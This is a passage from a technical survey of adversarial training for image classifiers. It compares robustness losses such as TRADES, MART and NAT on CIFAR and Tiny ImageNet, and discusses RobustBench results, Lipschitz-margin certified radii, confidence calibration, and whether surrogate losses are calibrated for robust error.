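| TRADES | 84.70 | 56.30 | 54.51 | 53.07 |
| MART | 84.17 | 58.10 | 54.51 | 51.11 |
| MAIL | 86.81 | 60.49 | 51.45 | 47.11 |

Under PGD, MAIL leads standard adversarial training by 4.2 points and MART leads it by 1.8, while TRADES shows no gain. Under AutoAttack, TRADES leads standard adversarial training by 1.15 points, while MART trails it by 0.8 and MAIL by 4.8. The order of the four methods is thus almost reversed between the two attacks, even though all of them train on adversarial examples.

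With ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, TRADES had 16.82% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 17.91% for standard adversarial training. MART reached 19.18%, so focusing on the most likely wrong class may help more when there are 200 classes. But MART also gives extra weight to misclassified images, which could also explain the result.

### Recurring confusions and shared targets

In *M3C*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2025) return to the idea of separating the true class from its closest competing classes. They observed that an adversarially trained classifier tends to confuse the correct class with the same ambiguous classes under many different attacks, which they call consistent class confusion. This is further evidence that the runner-up pattern persists after adversarial training, at least in some form.

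M3C uses the pattern to prepare a network for attacks absent from its training. Its adversarial confusion loss separates the most confused classes and weights images according to the network's uncertainty. A gradient-based attention mechanism suppresses the features responsible for the confusion. Fu and colleagues compare M3C with existing adversarial training methods and report that it significantly improves robustness to unseen attacks on several datasets and networks.

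If every attack exploits the same confusions, removing them under one attack should plausibly help against the rest. However, many common attacks follow similar gradients, which may partly explain why they exploit the same confusions. MART's results also show that a gain on unseen attacks does not guarantee a gain on the strongest one.

In *ProbsCut*, Han, Ge and Li (2026) constrain a different quantity, the probability of the true class across all images of that class. They first split the error under attack into bias and variance. According to their publisher, HEP Journals (2026), the method keeps an "optimal expected probability" for each class and updates it along with the weights. A global loss pulls each image's true-class probability towards this value, which should reduce the variance between images. A local loss matches the probabilities on each clean image to those on its attacked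 version, much as TRADES does. Users can add the global loss to TRADES or MART.

The global loss is a KL divergence with a single element, a · log(a/b), which isn't smallest when a and b are equal. If a is the shared value and b is the network's probability, the loss keeps falling as b rises, so it acts like cross-entropy with a weight for each class. If the roles are reversed, the loss is smallest when the network's probability is about 37% of the shared value. Whether the loss moves the probabilities for different images towards the shared value therefore depends on the direction of the divergence and the terms it is combined with.

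### Standard-deviation-inspired regularisation

Fakorede and colleagues add one term to standard adversarial training or TRADES. For K classes, it measures the spread of the false-class probabilities around the true class's:

M = √[ Σ (f_j − f_y)² / (K − 1) ], summed over the false classes

Training minimises the usual loss minus β · M on adversarial images, where M is the root-mean-square probability gap and β = 3. The M term applies only when the network classifies the attacked image correctly, because otherwise training could increase M by pushing the true class's probability further below those of competing classes.

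The gains under AutoAttack are consistent. All figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over three training runs, and "SDI" marks the added term.

| Data and network | Standard | Standard + SDI | TRADES | TRADES + SDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 51.92 | 53.57 | 53.07 | 54.21 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 47.95 | 49.56 | 48.96 | 50.80 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 24.07 | 26.38 | 24.65 | 26.45 |
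| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 45.95 | 47.15 | 46.45 | 49.21 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 17.91 | 20.01 | 16.82 | 19.71 |

The variation between runs is about 0.1 points, far smaller than the gains. On the WideResNet, the term added 0.45 points to standard training under PGD and 1.65 under AutoAttack. A loss that only hindered PGD would usually show a larger gain under PGD than under AutoAttack. The gain also remained at every value of β from 1 to 5, although it fell to 0.8 points at β = 5.

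Fakorede and colleagues offer another argument against gradient masking. They found that attacking networks by minimising M was almost as effective as maximising cross-entropy. On a standard adversarially trained ResNet-18, the two attacks left 53.95% and 52.78% accuracy respectively. But they ran this test on networks trained without the new term. It shows that M has useful gradients in those networks, but it provides little evidence about networks trained with M, for which the AutoAttack results are better evidence.

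Their explanation is that the term widens the gaps between the true class and the false ones. That holds when the true class's probability rises, but when it is fixed, M rewards unequal probabilities among the false classes. For probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, M is 0.25. For 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, it rises to 0.29, even though the gap to the runner-up has shrunk from 0.25 to 0.1. This happens because M squares the gaps, so one wide gap counts for more than two moderate ones.

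The term still lowers the runner-up in the second case, but it pushes that class only 1.9 times as hard as the third class, whereas cross-entropy pushes it four times as hard. The term's success is therefore some evidence against the idea that a robust loss should concentrate on the runner-up.

### Flat or sparse false-class probabilities

GCE, COT and label smoothing all favour equal probabilities for the false classes. *Nasty Adversarial Training* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2026) instead favours a sparse distribution, in which a few false classes hold most of the remaining probability. The name comes from "nasty training", which makes a network's outputs hard for a rival to copy and, as a side effect, produces sparse probabilities.

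Papernotes, a website that summarises research papers, gives the objective. The method, NAT, first trains an ordinary network a on clean images and freezes it. It then trains the target network t on clean and adversarial images with:

L_NAT = cross-entropy(t) − ω · KL( t ‖ a )

Because of the minus sign, the loss is lower when the target differs more from the ordinary network. The logits are divided by a temperature before the KL term is computed, which softens both sets of probabilities. Each batch requires one extra pass through the frozen network.

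A small example, which ignores the temperature, shows why this produces sparsity. Suppose the ordinary network gives probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, with the true class first. A target of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.30 from these probabilities, while a target of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 has a divergence of 0.44, so the second scores better under the objective. GCE ranks them the other way, with a loss of −0.93 for the first and 0 for the second at α = 1/3.

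According to Papernotes, Zhou and colleagues explain the sparsity with a series expansion. Its second-order term divides the squared difference between the two networks' probabilities by the target's probability, so it grows for unlikely classes and drives their probabilities towards zero. But the series converges only while the ordinary network's probability is at most twice the target's, so it fails as the target's probability approaches zero, the case it is meant to explain. A simpler explanation uses the entropy of the target's probabilities. When the ordinary network gives the false classes equal probability, the divergence grows as this entropy falls.

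Papernotes gives these accuracies, in per cent, for WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) also perturbs the network's weights during training, and LAS-AWP combines AWP with a learned attack strategy.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Average over attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.17 | 51.67 | 59.46 |
| TRADES | 85.72 | 53.40 | 60.28 |
| AWP | 85.57 | 53.90 | 61.74 |
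| LAS-AWP | 87.74 | 55.52 | 58.80 |
| NAT, best checkpoint | 89.15 | 52.95 | 65.88 |

NAT has the highest accuracy on clean images and on average, but under AutoAttack it scores only 1.28 points above standard training and below the other three methods. The AutoAttack figure matters more because the average includes weaker attacks. NAT does better on CIFAR-100, where it scores 30.85% under AutoAttack, compared with 27.86% for standard training and 30.77% for LAS-AWP. Higher clean accuracy is a benefit in both cases.

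Both designs are reasonable. Giving the false classes equal probabilities leaves a wider gap between the true class and the runner-up, 0.7 in the example above against 0.6 for the sparse target. Uneven probabilities can preserve information about which classes look alike. According to Papernotes, the second-highest probabilities in NAT's outputs fall on related classes such as cat and dog, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that the network has learned features that generalise.

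Wu, Wang and Chen (2024), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, found that robust networks tend to give smoother and better calibrated outputs. They blame one-hot labels for overconfidence and for robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on new images falls as training continues. Smoother outputs can put less probability on the true class without dividing the rest equally, so this finding doesn't necessarily support flat designs. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are smoother than a one-hot label but less even than GCE's ideal. NAT also discourages extreme confidence, because it rewards a network for differing from an ordinary one, which is extremely confident.

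The limited evidence under strong attacks leans towards uneven probabilities across the false classes. Fakorede and colleagues' term, which mildly encourages unevenness, and NAT both improved on standard adversarial training under AutoAttack. Label smoothing gained nothing against Ma and colleagues' attack, and GCE gained almost nothing even against PGD. But each of these losses also changes the true class's probability and the weight of each image. To isolate the effect of unevenness, researchers would have to vary how probability is spread across the false classes while holding the other two fixed.

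### Loss, data and model size on RobustBench

RobustBench's top CIFAR-10 entry in April 2026, a WideResNet-94-16 trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images, kept 73.71% accuracy at 8/255. The best network trained without additional images kept 58.09%.

The closest matches on the leaderboard suggest that most of this difference comes from data and size. Mainly one thing changes in each row below. The figures are percentage accuracies under AutoAttack, and the CIFAR-100 rows come from RobustBench's separate list for that dataset.

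| What changed | What stayed the same | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, 20 million synthetic images | 67.31 → 67.73 | 0.42 |
| Loss | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10, 50 million synthetic images | 38.83 → 39.18 | 0.35 |
| Additional images | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 57.20 → 65.88 | 8.68 |
| Size, PreActResNet-18 to WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10, 1 million synthetic images | 56.66 → 64.25 | 7.59 |
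| Size, WideResNet-28-10 to 70-16 | CIFAR-100, 50 million synthetic images | 38.83 → 42.67 | 3.84 |

The new loss in the first two rows is a reworked KL divergence. Those rows compare networks from different papers, so other training details may also differ. In the last three rows, both networks come from the same paper. The gains from data and size are roughly ten to twenty times the gains from the loss.

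Losses may matter more when training without additional images. TRADES reached 53.08% robust accuracy with a WideResNet-34-10 in 2019, and the best entry for that network without extra data reached 58.04%. That five-point gain also reflects better attacks during training, weight perturbation and data augmentation. Fakorede and colleagues' term adds between one and three points in this setting.

RobustBench doesn't list training lengths, but other figures show that the training procedure can matter as much as the loss. NAT's accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.95% at its best checkpoint and 50.23% at the end of training, a difference of 2.7 points, which is about twice the method's gain over standard training. Mądry and colleagues' WideResNet-34-10 reached 44.04%, whereas Fakorede and colleagues reached 51.92% with the same architecture and loss and no additional images. Comparing a new loss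 with an old baseline can easily make improvements in the procedure look like gains from the loss.

A better loss is still attractive because it adds little computation. Fakorede and colleagues' term adds at most four seconds to each pass through the data on a ResNet-18, while the extra images and larger networks used by the leading models require far more computation. One or two more points are therefore worth having for someone who has already decided to use adversarial training.

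But gains of that size need careful testing. *MeanSparse* (2024) changes an adversarially trained network's features after training by blocking small variations around their average. On RobustBench's top CIFAR-10 network, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An adaptive attack that replaced the blocking step with a smoother approximation when computing gradients reduced this to 73.10%, below the original network's accuracy. The same reversal occurred on two other networks. AutoAttack should be more reliable for testing a new loss, because a loss adds no such step to the finished network. However, neither NAT nor Fakorede and colleagues' networks appeared on the CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 leaderboard in early April 2026, so the evidence for their gains comes from their designers' own tests.

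## Whether a larger gap or better calibration moves the decision boundary

A network is robust on an image if its decision boundary, the set of points where the predicted class changes, lies far from that image. The losses described so far act on logits and probabilities, and their designers expect them to push the boundary away from the image, but sceptics doubt that they do.

### Rescaling the logits

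Dividing all the logits by the same positive constant changes every probability but leaves the boundary where it was. For the cat photograph, whose logits are 3, 2 and 0, it gives:

| Divisor | Cat | Dog | Truck | Probability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.760 |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 | 0.446 |
| 2 | 0.547 | 0.332 | 0.122 | 0.215 |
| 10 | 0.378 | 0.342 | 0.280 | 0.036 |

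The answer is "cat" in every row. Rescaling doesn't change the answer for altered images either. Suppose an attack changes the logits to 2.4 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 0.1 for truck. Dividing them by ten gives 0.24, 0.25 and 0.01, and the answer is still "dog". The original and rescaled networks therefore have the same adversarial examples, and the smallest successful change to each image is the same size.

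Dividing a network's logits by a positive constant changes its calibration but corrects no errors and removes no adversarial examples. Suppose a two-class network assigns a probability of 0.95 to its answer on each image in a set but is right on only 73% of them. Dividing its logits by three lowers the probability to 0.73, which matches its accuracy. Researchers call this temperature scaling and often use it to calibrate a trained network.

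The wider probability gaps that Li and colleagues measured for the PC loss are therefore weak evidence that the loss moves the decision boundary. In a two-class example that starts from their average gap for cross-entropy, multiplying the logits by 1.075 reproduces the increase on CIFAR-100, and multiplying them by 1.785 reproduces the increase on Tiny ImageNet.

### When a gap does guarantee robustness

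A logit gap guarantees robustness when it comes with a known Lipschitz constant. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved a simple version for Euclidean distance. Let m be the logit gap on an image, δ the change to the image, and L a number such that the whole list of logits never moves by more than L · ‖δ‖. The proof has four steps:

1. If the true class's logit changes by a and a false class's by b, then √(a² + b²) is at most L · ‖δ‖.
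2. The gap between the two classes shrinks by at most |a| + |b|, which happens when the true logit falls and the false one rises.
3. For a given value of a² + b², the sum |a| + |b| is largest when the two are equal, so the gap shrinks by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖.
4. Every false class starts at least m behind, so none can overtake the true class while √2 · L · ‖δ‖ is below m.

No change smaller than the following radius can alter the answer:

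r = m / (√2 · L)

The cat photograph has a logit gap of 1. If L is 2, the certified radius is 1/2.83, or 0.354. Multiplying all the logits by ten raises the gap to 10 and L to 20, so the radius is unchanged. On a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, a Euclidean change of 0.354 spread evenly moves each value by about 0.0064, or 1.6 levels out of 255.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for other distance measures. For a per-pixel budget, the radius is m/(2L), where L now limits the largest change in any logit relative to the largest change in any pixel value. The factor of 2 appears because one logit can fall by L · ε while another rises by the same amount.

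The certified radius is only a lower limit on the distance to the boundary. Brau and colleagues explain that, in the two-class case, the gradient of the difference between the logits must have a length of exactly 1 around the boundary for the radius to equal the distance. If the gradient is shorter, the difference grows more slowly than the distance, and the radius underestimates it. A certificate also guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, so a wrong prediction can be certified too.

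L is hard to find for an ordinary network. Most standard layers, though not attention layers, have a Lipschitz constant, and multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper limit for the whole network. But the product can be enormous. If each of 13 layers can double a change, L is at most 8,192, and the cat's gap of 1 guarantees a radius of only 0.00009. The real distance may be much larger, but it can't be determined from the gap. Brau and colleagues note that a standard network can have a much larger gap than a Lipschitz-bounded one, and that gap can still disappear over a much shorter distance.

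### Training for a certified radius

Lipschitz-margin training builds the certificate into the loss. The user chooses a radius c, and during training the method adds √2 · c · L to the logit of every false class before computing cross-entropy. With this addition, the network classifies an image correctly only if the image's certified radius exceeds c.

In the cat photograph example, setting L = 2 and c = 0.5 gives a handicap of 1.41, so the logits become 3, 3.41 and 1.41. Dog now has the highest logit, and the loss rises from 0.35 to 1.00. Multiplying the logits by ten would lower ordinary cross-entropy, but here it also multiplies L by ten, which raises the handicap to 14.1 and the loss to about 4.2. To get the image right, training has to widen the gap between the cat and dog logits relative to L.

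The method re-estimates L at every update. It repeatedly applies each layer to a trial vector, which converges on the direction that the layer amplifies most. One repetition per update is enough because the weights change slowly, and it takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch. If c is set too high, the optimal network is one that produces the same output for every image.

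Tsuzuku and colleagues first tested a small network. The median certified radius was 0.012 with ordinary training and 1.02 with their method. The DeepFool attack fooled the ordinarily trained network with changes of median size 0.97. An attack gives an upper limit on the distance to the decision boundary and a certificate gives a lower limit, so their method increased the median distance from at most 0.97 to at least 1.02.

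Training also made the certificate more accurate. The calculated L was about 40 times the largest rate of change they could find in the ordinary network, but only 1.4 times the largest in the network trained with their method.

They then trained a 16-layer network on SVHN and attacked it with the Carlini–Wagner attack. The table gives accuracy in per cent for perturbations of different Euclidean norms. Parseval networks and spectral norm regularisation are earlier methods that limit how much each layer amplifies its input.

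| Size of change | Lipschitz-margin training | Weight decay | Parseval network | Spectral norm regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.38 | 98.31 | 98.30 | 98.27 |
| 0.2 | 86.90 | 72.38 | 71.35 | 73.66 |
| 0.5 | 55.11 | 20.98 | 17.92 | 20.35 |
| 1.0 | 17.69 | 2.02 | 0.94 | 1.39 |

The two earlier methods did no better than weight decay. Tsuzuku and colleagues say this is because neither method widens the gap and neither constrains the normalisation layers, which can undo the limits on the other layers. The attack used only 100 iterations and no random restarts, so the accuracies in the table are upper limits. The certificates on this network were much weaker, with a median radius of just over 0.029.

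### Certified accuracy today

Newer designs fix the Lipschitz constant L in advance by using only layers that cannot amplify a change in their input. These layers are usually built from orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of any vector they multiply. L is then 1 for the whole network, and the certified radius is the logit gap m divided by √2. Training often uses the hinge loss max(0, √2 · L · ε − m), which is zero once the radius reaches the target ε.

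*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports some of the best results for this kind of network. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly with a radius at least as large as the one shown. The network in the second row is twice as large and was trained with extra synthetic images.

| Data | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
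| CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, synthetic images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

A comparable design from 2021 reached 61.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 and 32.1% at 108/255. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues reached 41.2% at 36/255 with a network of two billion parameters. A second network, trained for a radius of 1, reached 22.4% at that radius, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network.

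These radii are Euclidean, so the percentages are not comparable with the per-pixel results in earlier sections. On CIFAR-10, a Euclidean radius of 36/255 covers every change of up to 0.65 levels per pixel value, and 108/255 covers changes of up to 1.9 levels. The usual per-pixel budget is 8 levels. No future attack can lower these guarantees, but they cover only small changes.

A certified image can have a small probability gap. With L = 1, a radius of 36/255 requires a logit gap of only 0.2, which is a probability gap of 0.10 when there are two classes. An ordinary network with a probability gap of 0.99 may have no useful guarantee.

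### The defenders' reply

Unlike rescaling, which is applied to a finished network, a loss acts during training, when each update can alter every layer. A penalty on the outputs may therefore produce different features and a different boundary. Li and colleagues make this claim for the PC loss with the logit constraint, which they expect to widen the gaps between classes in feature space as well as the gaps between probabilities.

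It is mathematically possible for a larger logit gap or better calibration to move the decision boundary. Lipschitz-margin training shows that a loss can move the boundary without adversarial examples, though that loss includes the network's Lipschitz constant. Kanai and colleagues found that bounding the logits made a network's convolution layers less sensitive, although strong attacks still succeeded.

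But wider gaps between classes in feature space would not show that the decision boundary had moved, because features can be rescaled too. Doubling all the features and halving the last layer's weights doubles the distance between the classes while leaving every logit the same.

A direct test would measure the distance in image space from test images to each network's decision boundary. Researchers could train two networks from the same cross-entropy warm-up, one with each loss, and search for the smallest change to each test image that alters each network's prediction. Since a failed search overestimates the distance, they would need several attacks, and certificates where available. Li and colleagues report probability gaps and accuracy under attack, but no distances.

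### Logit gaps and measured distances

In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) measured distances to the decision boundary, but to answer a different question, whether the logit gap shows which images a given network is most vulnerable on. For 32 adversarially trained networks, they estimated the distance for all 10,000 test images using FAB, the minimal-change attack from AutoAttack. As a check, they compared robust accuracy under AutoAttack with the share of correctly classified images whose distance was above 8/255. The two differed on average by 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.48 for CIFAR-100.

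They then ranked the images by logit gap and by distance from the decision boundary, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On CIFAR-100, τ ranged from 0.74 to 0.85. On CIFAR-10, it was between 0.68 and 0.82 for 17 of the 19 networks. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.75 means that the image with the larger gap is also further from the boundary in 87.5% of pairs.

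The other two CIFAR-10 networks had values of 0.28 and 0.43. Both came from methods designed to directly increase the distance to the boundary, and the one at 0.43 had 63.89% robust accuracy, among the highest in the study. So a network can have distant boundaries even when its logit gaps predict that distance poorly. Across all the networks, the strength of the correlation did not depend on robust accuracy.

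A small Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee that the logit gap correlates with distance to the decision boundary either. Suppose the gap can't exceed the distance. One image might have a distance of 1 and a gap of 0.9, and another a distance of 2 and a gap of 0.5. Both are within the limit, but the image with the smaller gap is farther from the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that ranking images by gap and by distance gives the same order when the layers before the last one roughly preserve distances, up to a constant factor, in the directions that lead to the boundary.

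For the two exceptions, they trained a small extra network that used the features to estimate the order of the distances. This raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 for one and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other. The features therefore contained information about distance that the logit gap had lost.

These correlations are across images within one network, but the claim for a new loss requires a comparison between two networks. Doubling a network's logits doubles every gap without changing τ or the distances. The study also left out networks trained only on clean images, for which nearly every image lies close to the boundary, so it offers little support for using the PC loss alone.

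A side result gives the defenders more support. Ngnawé and colleagues trained several ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, changing only the loss. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 36.91% with standard adversarial training, 40.08% with clean logit pairing, 40.21% with adversarial logit pairing and 42.23% with TRADES. If AutoAttack missed few adversarial examples, the two pairing penalties moved the boundary beyond 8/255 for another 3% or so of the images. The paper gives one figure per method, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

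### Confidence calibration and robustness

Temperature scaling can change a network's calibration without changing its robustness, but the two may still be correlated in trained networks. In 2021 Yao Qin and colleagues found that predictions tend to be worse calibrated on images that an attacker can easily push into another class. They used this to improve calibration by smoothing the labels more for easily attacked images. Neither this result nor Wu and colleagues' observation that robust networks have better calibrated outputs shows that calibrating a network makes it robust.

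In 2020, David Stutz and colleagues introduced confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which trains a network to be less confident on adversarial images. The trained classifier then rejects any input on which its confidence is below a threshold. Although they trained only on attacks that limit the change to each pixel, the method also helped against larger changes and other types of attack. "Calibrated" is used loosely here, because the aim is low confidence on attacked images rather than confidence that matches accuracy.

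If a classifier refuses to answer when its confidence is below a threshold, an attack succeeds only when the wrong answer reaches that threshold. Suppose a cat image crosses into "dog" after a change of 2/255, but the network's confidence in "dog" stays below the threshold until 10/255. The boundary between the classes is still 2/255 away, but the attacker needs a change five times as large to get an accepted wrong answer. The drawback is that the classifier also rejects some clean images. Evaluators have to search for confident errors, because an attack that stops at the first wrong answer would mostly find images that the classifier rejects.

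### Calibrated surrogate losses for robust error

Theorists have separately studied whether minimising a training loss also minimises the error under attack. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) proves that no convex loss has this property for linear models with two classes. A loss is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line segment joining any two of its points. Cross-entropy and the ordinary hinge loss are both convex in the logit gap.

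If a linear score a has a weight vector of length 1, the absolute value of a is the input's Euclidean distance to the decision boundary, and the sign of a gives the predicted class. An attacker who can move the input by a distance of up to 0.5 can therefore change the prediction whenever a lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

Now take an ambiguous input that belongs to each class half the time. At a score of 0, the attacker always wins, so the robust error is 1. At a score of 1, the answer is safe from attack and right half the time, so the error is 0.5. A suitable loss should therefore be lower at 1 than at 0. These are the average losses over the two labels:

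| Loss | Score 0 | Score 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust error, budget 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.693 | 0.813 |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − a) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ramp | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Ramp shifted by 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.625 |

For any convex loss, the average of its values at a and −a is at least its value at 0. So when the two labels are equally likely, a score of 0 always minimizes the expected loss, even though it lies on the decision boundary, the worst place under attack. This failure can also occur when one label is more likely. If one class has probability 0.55, the best score under cross-entropy is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, which is still within the attacker's reach.

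The ramp loss falls in a straight line from 1 at a score of −1 to 0 at a score of 1, and is flat outside that range. It isn't convex, but it is symmetric, so its values at any score and at the negative of that score average 0.5. The paper shows that symmetric losses such as the ramp and the sigmoid are not calibrated for robust error either. Shifting the ramp to the right penalises scores close to the boundary and puts the minimum beyond the attacker's reach. The paper recommends calibrated nonconvex losses for this reason.

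*Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) concludes that many commonly used surrogate losses have no guarantee, but it proves positive results for several families of losses under realisability assumptions. These require, roughly, that some classifier in the family being trained can classify the data robustly. The paper separates calibration, which considers one input at a time, from consistency, which considers the whole data distribution. The difference matters under attack because the score at one point affects the robust error of every input within the attack budget of that point.

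In 2022 Laurent Meunier and colleagues gave a counterexample that doesn't depend on linear models. In it, all the inputs lie within one perturbation budget of each other, and a coin flip decides each label. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of 0.5. If the score is instead −1/n at a single point and +1/n everywhere else, an attacker can reach either sign from any input, so the robust error is 1 for every n. Yet as n grows, all the scores approach zero, and the worst-case value of any convex loss approaches its minimum. Training could therefore come arbitrarily close to that minimum while every answer remained open to attack.

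Natalie Frank and Jonathan Niles-Weed later worked out which losses avoid this for two classes, with no restriction on the shape of the classifier. A loss must pass the test in the table, which requires that some score give a lower average loss on an ambiguous input than a score of zero does. The shifted ramp passes, but no convex loss does.

### What the theorems imply for the PC loss

With two classes, the PC loss is max(0, ξ − g), where g is the probability gap and ξ is the margin. This hinge is bounded and isn't convex in the logits, so the theorem about convex losses doesn't directly apply. But it is convex in g, and swapping the label changes the sign of g. The loss averaged over the two labels is therefore never below its value at g = 0, so it fails Frank and Niles-Weed's test. The counterexample also applies to the PC loss, so even adversarial training with it has no general guarantee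 of minimising robust error.

The logit constraint makes this worse for ambiguous images. At the published margin, the average PC loss is 0.995 for every gap between −0.995 and 0.995. The penalty adds 0.05 times the logit gap whenever the answer is right, which is half the time, so the average total loss is lowest at the boundary and 0.05 higher two units away from it.

This may matter little for photographs, because people agree on the label of most of them, and the failures described above all come from inputs with uncertain labels. The theorems also don't rank losses that lack the guarantee. Cross-entropy also lacks it, yet adversarial training with cross-entropy produces much of the reported robustness. The proofs concern two classes and a fully minimized loss, and they don't cover a deep network partway through training on a limited set of images.

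The positive results for linear models do not carry over to a deep network trained on clean images. A linear model's score measures distance to the boundary, so a loss that penalises small scores also penalises short distances. A deep network's score need not track distance. For example, if images have a single pixel, with a cat at 0 and a dog at 1, a network can give both images a probability gap of 0.999 whether its boundary is at 0.5 or at 0.001. The PC loss is zero in both cases, so only something else, such as a limit on L, adversarial examples or the bias of the training procedure, can favour the boundary at 0.5.
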